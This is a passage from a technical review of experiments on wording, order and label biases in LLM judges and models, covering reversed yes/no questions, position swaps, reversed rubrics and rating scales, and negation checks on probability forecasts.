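Hwang and colleagues conclude that Llama models tend to agree and OpenAI models tend to reject. The appendix defines the agreement score as a judge's overall share of "yes" answers minus one half, which is the share a consistent judge would have. The main text calls the score "mean-centred", which could instead mean that it compares each judge with the average of the 14. In that case a positive score would show only that a judge agreed more than the others did, which would not support the conclusion. The printed scores fit the appendix, since they average −1.3 percentage points, and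 scores centred on the group would average zero.

The sign of each score therefore shows which way the judge leaned. All four Llama models answered "yes" more than half the time, all four OpenAI models did so less than half the time, and the six Qwen models split evenly. But the leans are small. The score is half the pair gap, and only Qwen 2.5 3B had a gap larger than 0.07 in either direction. The average for people answering survey questions is 0.10.

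A judge with a small gap can also contradict itself often, because the gap is the share of double "yes" answers minus the share of double "no" answers. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on roughly 63% of all items, but its gap is almost exactly zero, so it must have given about as many double "yes" answers as double "no" answers. Subtracting one fixed correction from its answers would therefore have achieved nothing. It may have favoured "yes" on some tasks and "no" on others. Across the judges, "yes" answers were more common on the grammar and toxicity questions and less common on the jailbreak and truthfulness questions.

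GPT-5 looks more like a judge with a consistent bias toward "no". The same arithmetic gives about 156 contradictory pairs among its 3,300 items, and GPT-5 answered "no" to both wordings in about 124 of those pairs.

### How many verdicts the pair could change

On the jailbreak task, GPT-5 contradicted itself on 32 of 300 responses (10.67%). Combining its two yes/no verdicts could flag at most those 32. On the other 268, GPT-5 gave the same verdict on both questions, so the average repeats that verdict even when it is wrong.

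Flagging the 32 responses doesn't improve accuracy by itself either. Exactly one verdict in each contradictory pair is right, so the two wordings average 16 correct verdicts on these responses. A developer who breaks the ties by coin toss will also get about 16 right. To do better, the developer needs a better tie-breaker, such as the judge's probabilities or a human reviewer. A reviewer who got all 32 right would add 16 correct verdicts, or 5.3 percentage points, to the two wordings' average accuracy.

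Hwang and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy with either question or with any combination of the two. They had the labels to measure it, at least for truthfulness and toxicity, where they balanced the data between the two classes. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a reversed pair detects an effect of wording, but it doesn't show whether the pair makes a judge more accurate.

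### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun tested moral stances rather than verdicts on texts. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. Each model received four versions of a proposal 30 times each and had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before explaining its answer. Agreeing that the man should rob the store, or disagreeing that he should not, counted as endorsing the robbery.

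| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models (one to four billion parameters) swing by 76 percentage points between the first and last rows. But the last version adds a goal and a condition as well as a "not", and few people would say "they should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". The plain reversal, from "should" to "should not", moves the small models by 53 points. Explicit reasoning seems to reduce the swing. The largest swing across the four versions averaged 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it.

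Much of the swing disappears when people read the explanations. Two annotators coded 198 responses by the stance each response expressed. The agree/disagree rule had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 of the 102 were not, which the paper reports as 38% overcounting. In 25 of the 39, the model's explanation opposed the action. For example, a model might answer "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong, as if it were disagreeing with the robbery instead of the sentence. The other 14 were mostly refusals or answers of "it depends".

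Across all models, the annotators' figures imply real endorsement of about 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". These estimates are rough because the sample is small, but they are much closer together than the small models' 24% and 77%. Under the negated wordings, the annotators found real endorsement of 32% to 36% in all three groups of models.

Averaging 24% and 77% gives about 50%, which makes the small models look evenly divided. If their real rate of endorsement is about a third, the plain "should" question is off by around ten points and the average is off by more. The pull toward "disagree" was apparently much stronger in one wording than in the other, so averaging left half of the difference in the score.

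Elkins and Chun interpret the small models' pair gap of −0.54 as blindness to negation, but their robbery figures don't fit this interpretation well. The small models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. A model that ignored the "not" would have agreed about equally often with both statements. In another dilemma, the small models always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that the soldier should not. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but the two answers are consistent. A tendency to answer "disagree" that varies by dilemma fits these two cases better than blindness to negation does, though it is probably too simple to explain all their data.

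They also tried replacing the annotators with an LLM judge, which could choose from five categories: support, opposition, permissible but not required, uncertain, and refusal. GPT-4o-mini matched the annotators on 81% of responses but misclassified all 24 that they had put in the last three categories. GPT-5-mini sorted every response into support or opposition. Overall accuracy hardly reveals the problem, since a judge could miss all 24 and still score 88%.

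Adding a third answer may not help a developer handle texts that are neither harmful nor safe. These two judges had such answers available and never used one correctly. A "no" to both questions in a reversed pair might then be the only sign that neither word fits, though an ambiguous one.

For models with a moderate swing, Elkins and Chun recommend asking the question in both polarities and flagging any inconsistency before showing a recommendation to a user. They list the claim that this reduces failures as "not yet tested".

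### Swapping the order of two answers

Developers already routinely ask an LLM judge twice and average the results when it compares two responses. They run the comparison in both orders because the judge may favour a response for coming first or second. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, include this position bias among 12 biases of LLM judges. They measure it by the share of verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped, and also record how many stay the same when the comparison is repeated unchanged.

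The algebra is the same as for a reversed pair, but with a bias toward the first position instead of toward "yes". The bias cancels if it is equally strong in both orders.

That condition is easier to believe here than for "harmful" and "safe". The question's wording stays the same, so there is no "not" to overlook and no antonym with a slightly different meaning. The answers "the first is better" and "the second is better" swap exactly, and a tie remains a tie. The judge also reads the same two responses both times, so their length and similarity, which may affect the pull, don't change.

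Position bias varies with the material. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges on which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. With two identical responses, Llama 3 8B favoured the first by a net 64 percentage points, but with real pairs the order shifted its results by only 4 points. Claude 3 Haiku's bias was toward the second response, and it rose from 11 points with identical responses to 29 with real pairs. A correction measured on one kind of pair would have failed on the other, but swapping the order within each pair needs no such measurement.

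Their experiment also found a bias that swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove. They took a response, made a copy that began with an apology for being unable to answer, and asked which of the two was safer. Both versions contained the same harmful content. When they averaged the results from both orders, GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 points. The apology moves with its response when the order changes, so averaging can't remove its effect. Reversing the question wouldn't remove the effect of a phrase that makes a text look safe either.

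Swapping can cancel a bias even if nobody has identified its cause. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a small Llama 2 model whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got all the positive reviews right but only 15% of the negative ones. By changing the letters and the order separately, they found that the model favoured the letter B, rather than positive answers or the last option. They advise rotating both letters and order so that such preferences average out.

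In this case, though, removing the cause of the bias worked well without any averaging. With the letters P and N instead of A and B, the model correctly classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones. Combining only the verdicts from the original prompt and its mirror image would have produced mostly ties because the bias was so strong.

### Reversed rubric criteria

Opposite wordings fit more naturally in a rubric than in a single question, because a rubric already contains many separate criteria. Current rubrics differ on whether they mix the two wordings. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces instructions that require a rubric-writing model to phrase every criterion "so that satisfying it is good for the response". This keeps marking simple, but any tendency of the judge to answer "satisfied" then raises every score. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark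 of legal tasks, includes negative criteria, and its judge prompt takes several paragraphs to explain that "met" for these criteria means the response has the fault and loses points.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how an LLM judge responds when a criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, whose criteria clinicians wrote, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, write the opposite of one criterion for each conversation. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged the same response against both versions, and should have changed its verdict every time.

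| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Different, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

These correspond to pair gaps of −0.82 and −0.62, far beyond any gap in the Hwang experiment. Averaging the two verdicts would produce a tie for most responses.

A pull toward "violated" doesn't explain all of this, because a response can violate both a criterion and its reversal. If the original criterion is that the response recommends a blood test, and the reversed one is that it advises against a blood test, a response that never mentions blood tests violates both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria changed the meaning as intended, but a reversed criterion can pass that check without being the exact negation of the original.

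The judge was also weak at the ordinary task. In a second experiment, the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge labelled both responses correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and swapped the labels in 17.8%. It called both satisfied in 21.7% and both violated in 22.7%, so it showed almost no preference for either word. Its overwhelming preference for "violated" in the first experiment was therefore probably due in large part to the reversed criteria themselves, or to responses that met few criteria of any kind.

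### Safety classifiers

Guard models are classifiers trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, so an obvious test is to swap the two labels. The closest experiment, in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), instead paraphrased texts without changing their meaning and counted how often six guard models changed their label. Labels changed less than 1% of the time when a model had confidently called a text safe, but 36% to 75% of the time when it had confidently called a text unsafe.

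Reversing the question would not address this, since the wording of the text stays the same. A developer may not be able to reverse the question for a guard model, because guard models are trained on a fixed set of labels and may not have learned to answer the opposite question.

### Reversed rating scales

The best-controlled test of averaging uses rating scales. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score responses by the same criteria on two scales, one where 5 meant excellent and one where 1 did. They then converted each reversed score r to 6 − r, so a judge that follows the meanings of the numbers should give the same result both times. A judge biased toward high numbers would score too generously on the normal scale and too harshly on the reversed one, much as a bias toward "yes" pushes the verdict in opposite directions when the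 question asks whether a response is "harmful" or "safe".

They also repeated the normal scale to measure how often each judge agreed with itself when nothing changed. On a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores on the normal and reversed scales 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 82%. On the repeated normal scale, Gemma reproduced its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4, a difference that the first comparison alone would not show.

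Across seven judges and five benchmarks, judges agreed with themselves less often when the scale was reversed than when the same scale was repeated in 34 of 35 cases, by up to 33 points. GPT-4o-mini was also slightly less consistent on the reversed scale when judging the summaries. It matched itself 87% of the time when the reversed scale was repeated, compared with 90% for the normal scale and 65% across the two.

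Some of the effect may come from the order of the descriptions. If the reversed scale still runs from 1 to 5, the judge reads the best description first. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed only that order, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 while each number kept its meaning. Between 20% and 46% of scores changed, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes could be chance, since between 2% and 36% of scores changed between identical runs in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

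On three benchmarks where the judge's scores had to pick out the better of two responses, averaging the scores from the normal and reversed questions was more accurate than using a single normal score in 17 of 21 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, which covers helpfulness and safety, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.9%. But averaging two scores can help even without reversing the question, because it can break ties. Two responses often get the same score on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, while an average can land on 3.5 and separate them.

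Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed average with two controls that also used two scores, one with the normal scale twice and one with the reversed scale twice. They did this for four open models on all five benchmarks. These are some of the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge and benchmark | Mixed minus normal twice | Mixed minus reversed twice |
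|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, RewardBench | +2.84 (1.90 to 3.79) | +0.19 (−0.51 to 0.90) |
| gpt-oss-120B, RewardBench | +2.12 (1.01 to 3.30) | −0.07 (−1.13 to 1.01) |
| Gemma-4-31B, JudgeBench | +1.56 (0.59 to 2.60) | +0.68 (−0.50 to 1.96) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, JudgeBench | −1.26 (−2.67 to 0.12) | −1.15 (−2.55 to 0.12) |

The mixed average did not clearly beat both controls in any of the 20 cases. Compared with using the normal scale twice, it was clearly better in four cases and clearly worse in two. It never differed clearly from using the reversed scale twice. For Gemma on RewardBench, the reversed scale was the better one, and using it twice beat using the normal scale twice by about 2.65 points, almost as much as the mixed average did.

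The mixed average is still useful to a developer who has no labelled data and can't tell which direction suits a judge, because it protects against choosing the worse one. But the result gives little support to the idea that opposite errors cancel and produce a better score than either direction alone. Kim and colleagues say that reversing a scale doesn't establish that the two biases are equal and opposite. They tested only whole-number scales and left yes/no verdicts to further research.

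## Experiments that vary wording, order and labels together

A reversed pair can show that wording changed a judge's answer, but not which part of the prompt was responsible. Suppose a judge answers "no" to both "is this harmful?" and "is this safe?", and each prompt ends with "answer yes or no". The judge may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or the answer that rejects whatever the question proposes, and in these prompts "no" is all three. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the order and labels of the answers along with the question.

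### A bias toward "no" in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that most language models lean toward "no" on moral dilemmas, while people don't. One of their four studies used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A typical model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

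The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Averaging opposite wordings would not remove this preference. A model that always advises doing nothing answers "no" to "do you leave?" and "yes" to "do you stay?". These answers are consistent, so the preference stays in the average as part of the model's stance.

To find out where the biases come from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The comparison covers only one model family. Chatbot training may also have a different effect on other tasks, since Bhatt and Ivanova found less yes/no bias on factual questions in models trained to follow requests.

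### Separating the word from its position

Huang put 20 dilemmas from the same materials to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. The experiment had 1.35 million trials. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

Huang asked the model either whether it approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, changing only the verb. Huang also listed the answers in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", which makes a two-by-two design with four prompts. If a model tends to answer "no", its pair gap stays the same when the order changes. If it tends to pick whichever answer comes last, the gap changes sign. The average of the two gaps measures the bias towards a word, and half their difference measures the bias towards a position.

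These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. The gap in the second row follows from the two components:

| Answers printed as | Pair gap | Part due to the word | Part due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| "no or yes" | −0.49 | −0.70 | +0.21 |

With the usual order, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions at least 91% of the time. Most of this came from the word, but swapping the order alone nearly halved the gap. The estimates use only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four matched prompts, because each of the other sets had at least one reply that was not a readable "yes" or "no".

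### Separating the word from the verdict

The two-by-two design cannot separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always carries that verdict. Huang separated them by replacing the words with letters. A prompt might ask whether the model approves and tell it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other versions swapped the letters, the order or the verb, giving eight prompts in a two-by-two-by-two design. "A" means "yes" in half the prompts and "no" in the other half, so a preference for the letter averages out. This leaves the pull toward whichever letter means "yes", which Huang calls verdict attachment. It is close to acquiescence as survey researchers use the term.

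| Model (reasoning off) | Pair gap with "yes or no" | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull toward the letter that means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's very large bias toward the negative answer depends on the answers being printed as words, since it disappears when the answers are letters. This also weakens the alternative explanation that the model is neutral and so rejects both verbs. A neutral model should also pick the letter that means "no" both times, and Sonnet 4.5 did not.

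Models can also favor one letter over another. Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.40 toward one of the two letters, though this estimate and its +0.04 come from only 11 dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". A developer who switches from words to letters should therefore also swap which letter stands for which answer.

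GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. When the answers were labelled with letters, it chose the affirmative answer to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" at least 42% of the time. Yet a developer who checked it with an ordinary reversed pair would find a gap of only −0.08 and conclude that it was almost unbiased. Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.26) and GPT-5.4-mini (+0.22), both with reasoning off, had a similar but weaker tendency to choose the affirmative answer.

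Huang interprets Luna's small gap as hiding a large bias. If the pull toward the affirmative verdict is also present when the answers are "yes" and "no", a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" must be offsetting it. But the affirmative pull might arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a label, in which case the small gap doesn't hide a bias. Huang ran the full eight-prompt design with five pairs of labels, and Luna leaned toward the affirmative answer with all five, at every reasoning setting. The effect is therefore not specific to the letters A and B, but this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

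The result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment on three models, replacing "approve" and "oppose" with questions about opposite actions, similar to "do you leave?" and "do you stay?". Luna's pull toward the affirmative letter fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, but Luna now showed a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no". Sonnet 4.5's gap grew slightly, to −0.96, and Haiku 4.5's grew from −0.74 to −0.94. The same model can therefore pass a test with one reversed pair and fail it with another, so a pair such as "harmful" and "safe" would need its own test.

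### Two uses of the pair

A developer can use the difference between the two answers to measure bias, or their average to estimate the judge's stance. Luna's results weaken the case for measuring bias this way much more than the case for estimating stance. If two biases offset each other in the difference, they also offset each other in each answer, and averaging removes any remaining bias that is equally strong in both questions.

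Huang checked the average against a measure of stance that didn't involve a yes/no answer. The models rated how acceptable each of the two actions was, and the difference between the ratings gave a stance from −1 to +1. Huang varied the scale's range (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which end was favourable. The ratings are balanced too, since the models judge both actions on scales that run in both directions.

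The ratings were much less sensitive to form than the yes/no answers. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the scale, whereas the yes/no pair gap reached 0.91. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a typical spread and the other a difference in one direction, but the contrast is large. In the median configuration, random differences between repeats made up only 9.8% of the variation in the ratings, and across the models 40% of repeated prompts got the same rating every time. Repeating the same version would have removed almost none of the variation that came from changing the form.

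The averaged yes/no answers ranked the dilemmas much as the other methods did. For Luna, their correlation with the graded stance was 0.92. Huang also had the models state in their own words what they would do, and had other models classify the replies. Across 21 configurations, this free-text stance had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the graded ratings and the averaged yes/no answers.

This is the best evidence so far that averaging opposite questions recovers something stable, but it doesn't validate using a single reversed pair, because the yes/no estimates combined many matched prompts in both orders. A correlation also can't show where the threshold belongs, because it would stay the same if every score were too high by the same amount or squeezed toward the middle. Sonnet 4.5's scores must have been squeezed, since a model that says "no" to both questions 91% of the time gets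 an average near 0.5 on almost every dilemma. A developer with only one yes-or-no answer to each question would see mostly ties.

Using both orders also helps when the position effect differs between the two questions. Suppose a judge favours the first option strongly when the question is about harm and weakly when it is about safety. A single reversed pair leaves half of that difference in the score. Averaging each question over both orders removes the position effect from each one separately. This takes four calls instead of two, and the pull of the word "yes" or "no" still cancels only if it is equally strong in both questions.

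In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) ran five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. They tested combinations of option order, option labels, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. The models favoured particular positions and labels, and these biases changed with the framing and with whether the model had to justify its answer. According to a Columbia Business School summary (2025), the models consistently favoured the first option, and pooling results from several differently worded prompts cancelled this out.

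### Why close cases show the most bias

In Huang's data, the two answers agree on dilemmas where the model has a firm view and split apart where it is nearly undecided. The additive model predicts this, since a constant pull barely moves a confident answer. Huang fits a version of that model to each configuration:

log-odds of choosing the action when "yes" means the action = (θ + m) / s

log-odds of choosing the action when "no" means the action = (θ − m) / s

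Here θ is the graded stance, m is the size of the bias in the same units, and s measures how gradually the model switches from one verdict to the other (it is not the probability that a text is safe). A small s means the model gives a firm verdict even when its ratings are close. The pull in log-odds is m / s. For Haiku 4.5, the word pull is −1.11, about as strong as the pull of 1 in the worked examples but toward "no".

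The formula explains why an average gap near zero can have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a gap of +0.01, and 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close calls, where a bias toward a word or position would have shown. Gemini 3 Flash also had a gap near zero, but only three of its dilemmas were close. The fit suggests that it had substantial biases toward the word "no" and toward the first option, but they partly offset each other and its firm views mostly hid them. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data reveal little about whether it had such biases.

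A developer should therefore test a harm filter on texts near its threshold, where the wording can decide the verdict.

Huang also tested whether the formula could predict Haiku 4.5's yes/no bias on ten new dilemmas. Huang calculated the predictions from the fit to the original dilemmas and the model's graded ratings of the new ones, and fixed them before reading any of the yes/no answers.

| Part of the pair gap | Original dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
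|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close, although reusing the old figure for position would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position. A developer could perhaps use such a fit to estimate how biased a judge will be on a new batch of texts, but not to correct its verdict on a particular text. Position also affected the "approve" and "oppose" questions quite differently in the new dilemmas, which the formula doesn't allow for.

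### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. The pair gap moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull of the word remained.

OpenAI's models responded differently. GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 with low effort, then fell to +0.11 with high effort. Luna's gap hardly changed across the same three settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its pull toward the affirmative letter fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Measuring only the pair gap would have missed this effect of reasoning on Luna.

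Asking a judge to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 generated no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. When Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), it typically used only seven of them. A developer testing whether reasoning helps a judge has to check how much reasoning the judge did.

### The same judgment in six languages

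Huang's dilemmas were all in English and mostly difficult. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) used up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, ranging from acceptable behaviour to clear violations. Eight models gave 1.1 million replies. Each story came with opposite questions, such as "was what Finn did wrong?" and "was what Finn did right?". The models answered with a free sentence, a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", or a letter standing for a complete statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

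On plain yes/no questions, every model leaned toward "no" in every language. The average bias, defined as half the pair gap, was −0.11, so the average gap was −0.22, about twice the average for people in surveys and in the opposite direction. Other tests gave mixed results, which suggests that the bias toward "no" is more consistent on moral questions than on questions about facts or contracts. Braun had reported a bias toward "no" in models' answers about legal texts, but only in English.

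A standard correction would still fail, because the size of the bias depended on the combination of model and language. It also depended on the story and was larger for acceptable behaviour than for violations.

When the models chose between lettered statements, they leaned the other way, toward the statement containing the term in the question. They were more likely to choose "I oppose" when asked whether they opposed an act than when asked whether they supported it. This lean averaged +0.08 and was also positive for every model in every language. All eight models therefore show a milder version of Luna's pattern, leaning toward "no" when they answer in words and toward the proposal when they choose a statement. The models also slightly preferred the statement listed second (+0.05). Swapping the order of the statements would balance that preference, but balancing the lean toward the named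 term requires asking opposite questions.

### When "yes" contradicts the sentence after it

Huang and colleagues also asked negative questions, such as "wasn't it wrong?" and "do you not agree?". A fixed rule counted "yes" as affirming the term in the question, so "yes" to "do you not agree?" counted as agreement. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified what the whole sentence asserted.

The opening word contradicted the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Three stronger checks matched the sentence in 93% to 96% of the conflicting replies to negative questions. They matched it in only about half of the conflicting replies to plain questions, so part of the 3.3% comes from classifier errors.

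In English, most of the trouble comes from particular constructions:

| English negative question | Replies in which "yes" or "no" fitted the fixed rule |
|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% |
| "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" | 22% |

When models answered "yes" to "do you not agree?", they usually went on to say that they did not agree. Results for this wording varied widely between models, from 1% to 50%. In Chinese, the closest equivalent of "wasn't it wrong?" fitted the rule only 21% of the time, so a prompt that works in English can fail in translation.

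Asking "is this not harmful?" as the reverse of "is this harmful?" comes close to the constructions that cause trouble. If the judge uses "yes" in a different sense from the one the developer assumes, reversing the answer counts it for the wrong side, and averaging the two answers cancels a clear verdict. Repeating the questions would not fix this, but reading the sentence after the judge's opening word would. Across the stories, scores from these sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from free replies to the same questions, whereas the opening words had a median correlation of only 0.67 with the sentences they introduced.

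### Letting the model answer in its own words

These results suggest replacing the reversed pair with another procedure that also takes two calls. The judge writes its assessment in a sentence, without having to choose a label, and a second model classifies the sentence.

Huang tested this on the dilemmas by asking models what they would do and telling them not to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. Two classifying models from different companies found that 97.5% of 23,035 replies clearly committed to one course of action rather than hedging. In the 22,471 replies that both classifiers treated as committed, they always agreed on which action the reply favoured. Swapping the order of the classifier's options changed none of 2,257 such verdicts, and changing its labels changed none of 1,123.

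The classifiers had more difficulty deciding whether a reply committed to anything. On 120 hard cases, Huang's reading agreed with one classifier 88% of the time and with the other 78%, and most of the disagreement was about whether the reply had committed. Elkins and Chun had found the same weakness in their LLM judges. The procedure replaces the question "is it harmful?" with "did the judge say it was harmful?", which is much easier to answer unless the judge is ambivalent.

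Free text also gives a coarser score. In the six-language study, 81% of the scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% from lettered statements. A developer who wants to rank texts or move a threshold would lose information. About 15% of the free sentences took both sides, added conditions or took no position, and the developer would need a rule for those.

Free sentences were less sensitive than lettered statements to which side the question named. Switching that side produced a large change in 8% of comparisons with free sentences and 27% with lettered statements. Because free sentences were still affected, the opening question has to be neutral or be asked in both wordings. Graded ratings keep the finer distinctions, but they also need balancing, because the developer has to choose what the scale measures and which end comes first.

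### Agreement without right answers

Moral dilemmas suit these experiments because researchers can test whether a model's stance is stable without settling which answer is correct. Without a correct answer to compare against, however, the experiments can't show whether any format makes a judge more accurate. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 in favour of the drastic action, while the other 22 configurations all opposed it. Its written explanations and free-text decision also supported the action. The methods therefore agree on Gemini 3 Flash's stance, but their agreement doesn't show whether that stance is right.

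The six-language study comes closest to an outside check, because 85 of its stories have published human ratings of how wrong the behaviour is. When the questions were plain and the answers were averaged over opposite wordings, the average rank correlation with these ratings was 0.63 for free sentences and 0.60 for yes/no answers. Dropping the yes/no format therefore made almost no difference with plain, balanced questions. Reading only the opening word of answers to negative questions lowered the correlation to 0.25. The study doesn't report the correlation for one wording alone, which a developer would need to judge what the balancing contributed.

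## Consistency checks on probabilities and confidence

Forecasts, unlike answers to moral dilemmas, can be tested for accuracy. A researcher can ask a model for the probability that an event will happen and, in a separate call, the probability that it won't, then score both answers once the outcome is known. The questions form a reversed pair, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. If averaging opposite wordings makes judgments more accurate, it should make these forecasts more accurate too.

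### What a failed check proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checks of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for questions where nobody can yet verify whether a model is right. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 failed the negation check on one-sentence forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to Donald Trump becoming US president and 0.7 to someone else becoming president. The pair gap is 0.2, so at least one probability must be off by 0.1 or more. The check reveals this error before the election but doesn't show which probability is wrong.

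Paleka and colleagues tested models on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and about 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the negated questions, and another model call checked that they were true negations.

They scored each pair by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it, and counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1, just reach this threshold. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but they score almost 0.06.

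OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. Its average score was 0.07 to 0.08, about what a model would get if it gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.75.

But o1-mini was just as inconsistent when the question was paraphrased rather than negated, failing on 56% and 53% of paraphrased pairs. Most of its inconsistency therefore seems to have come from chance or from sensitivity to any rewording. GPT-4o-mini did have more difficulty with negation. On the news set, it failed on 43% of negated pairs and 27% of paraphrased ones.

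### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

On the questions from forecasting sites, forecasters that were less consistent on the negation check also tended to have larger errors, as they should if the check measures forecasting skill. The correlation between inconsistency and Brier loss was 0.60. On the news questions it was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters did slightly worse. Paleka and colleagues compared fewer than 15 combinations of model and prompt, so a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance.

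Even the 0.60 correlation is not very informative, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated at 0.55 with their errors on the same forecasting questions.

A check on conditional probabilities did much better. The probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, should equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecast error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. One likely reason is that this check is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but fails this one, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

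Consistency under negation can also get worse while other kinds of consistency improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast. The training cut violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75% and violations between paraphrases by 33%, but raised violations of the negation check by 46%.

### Combining each forecast with its negation

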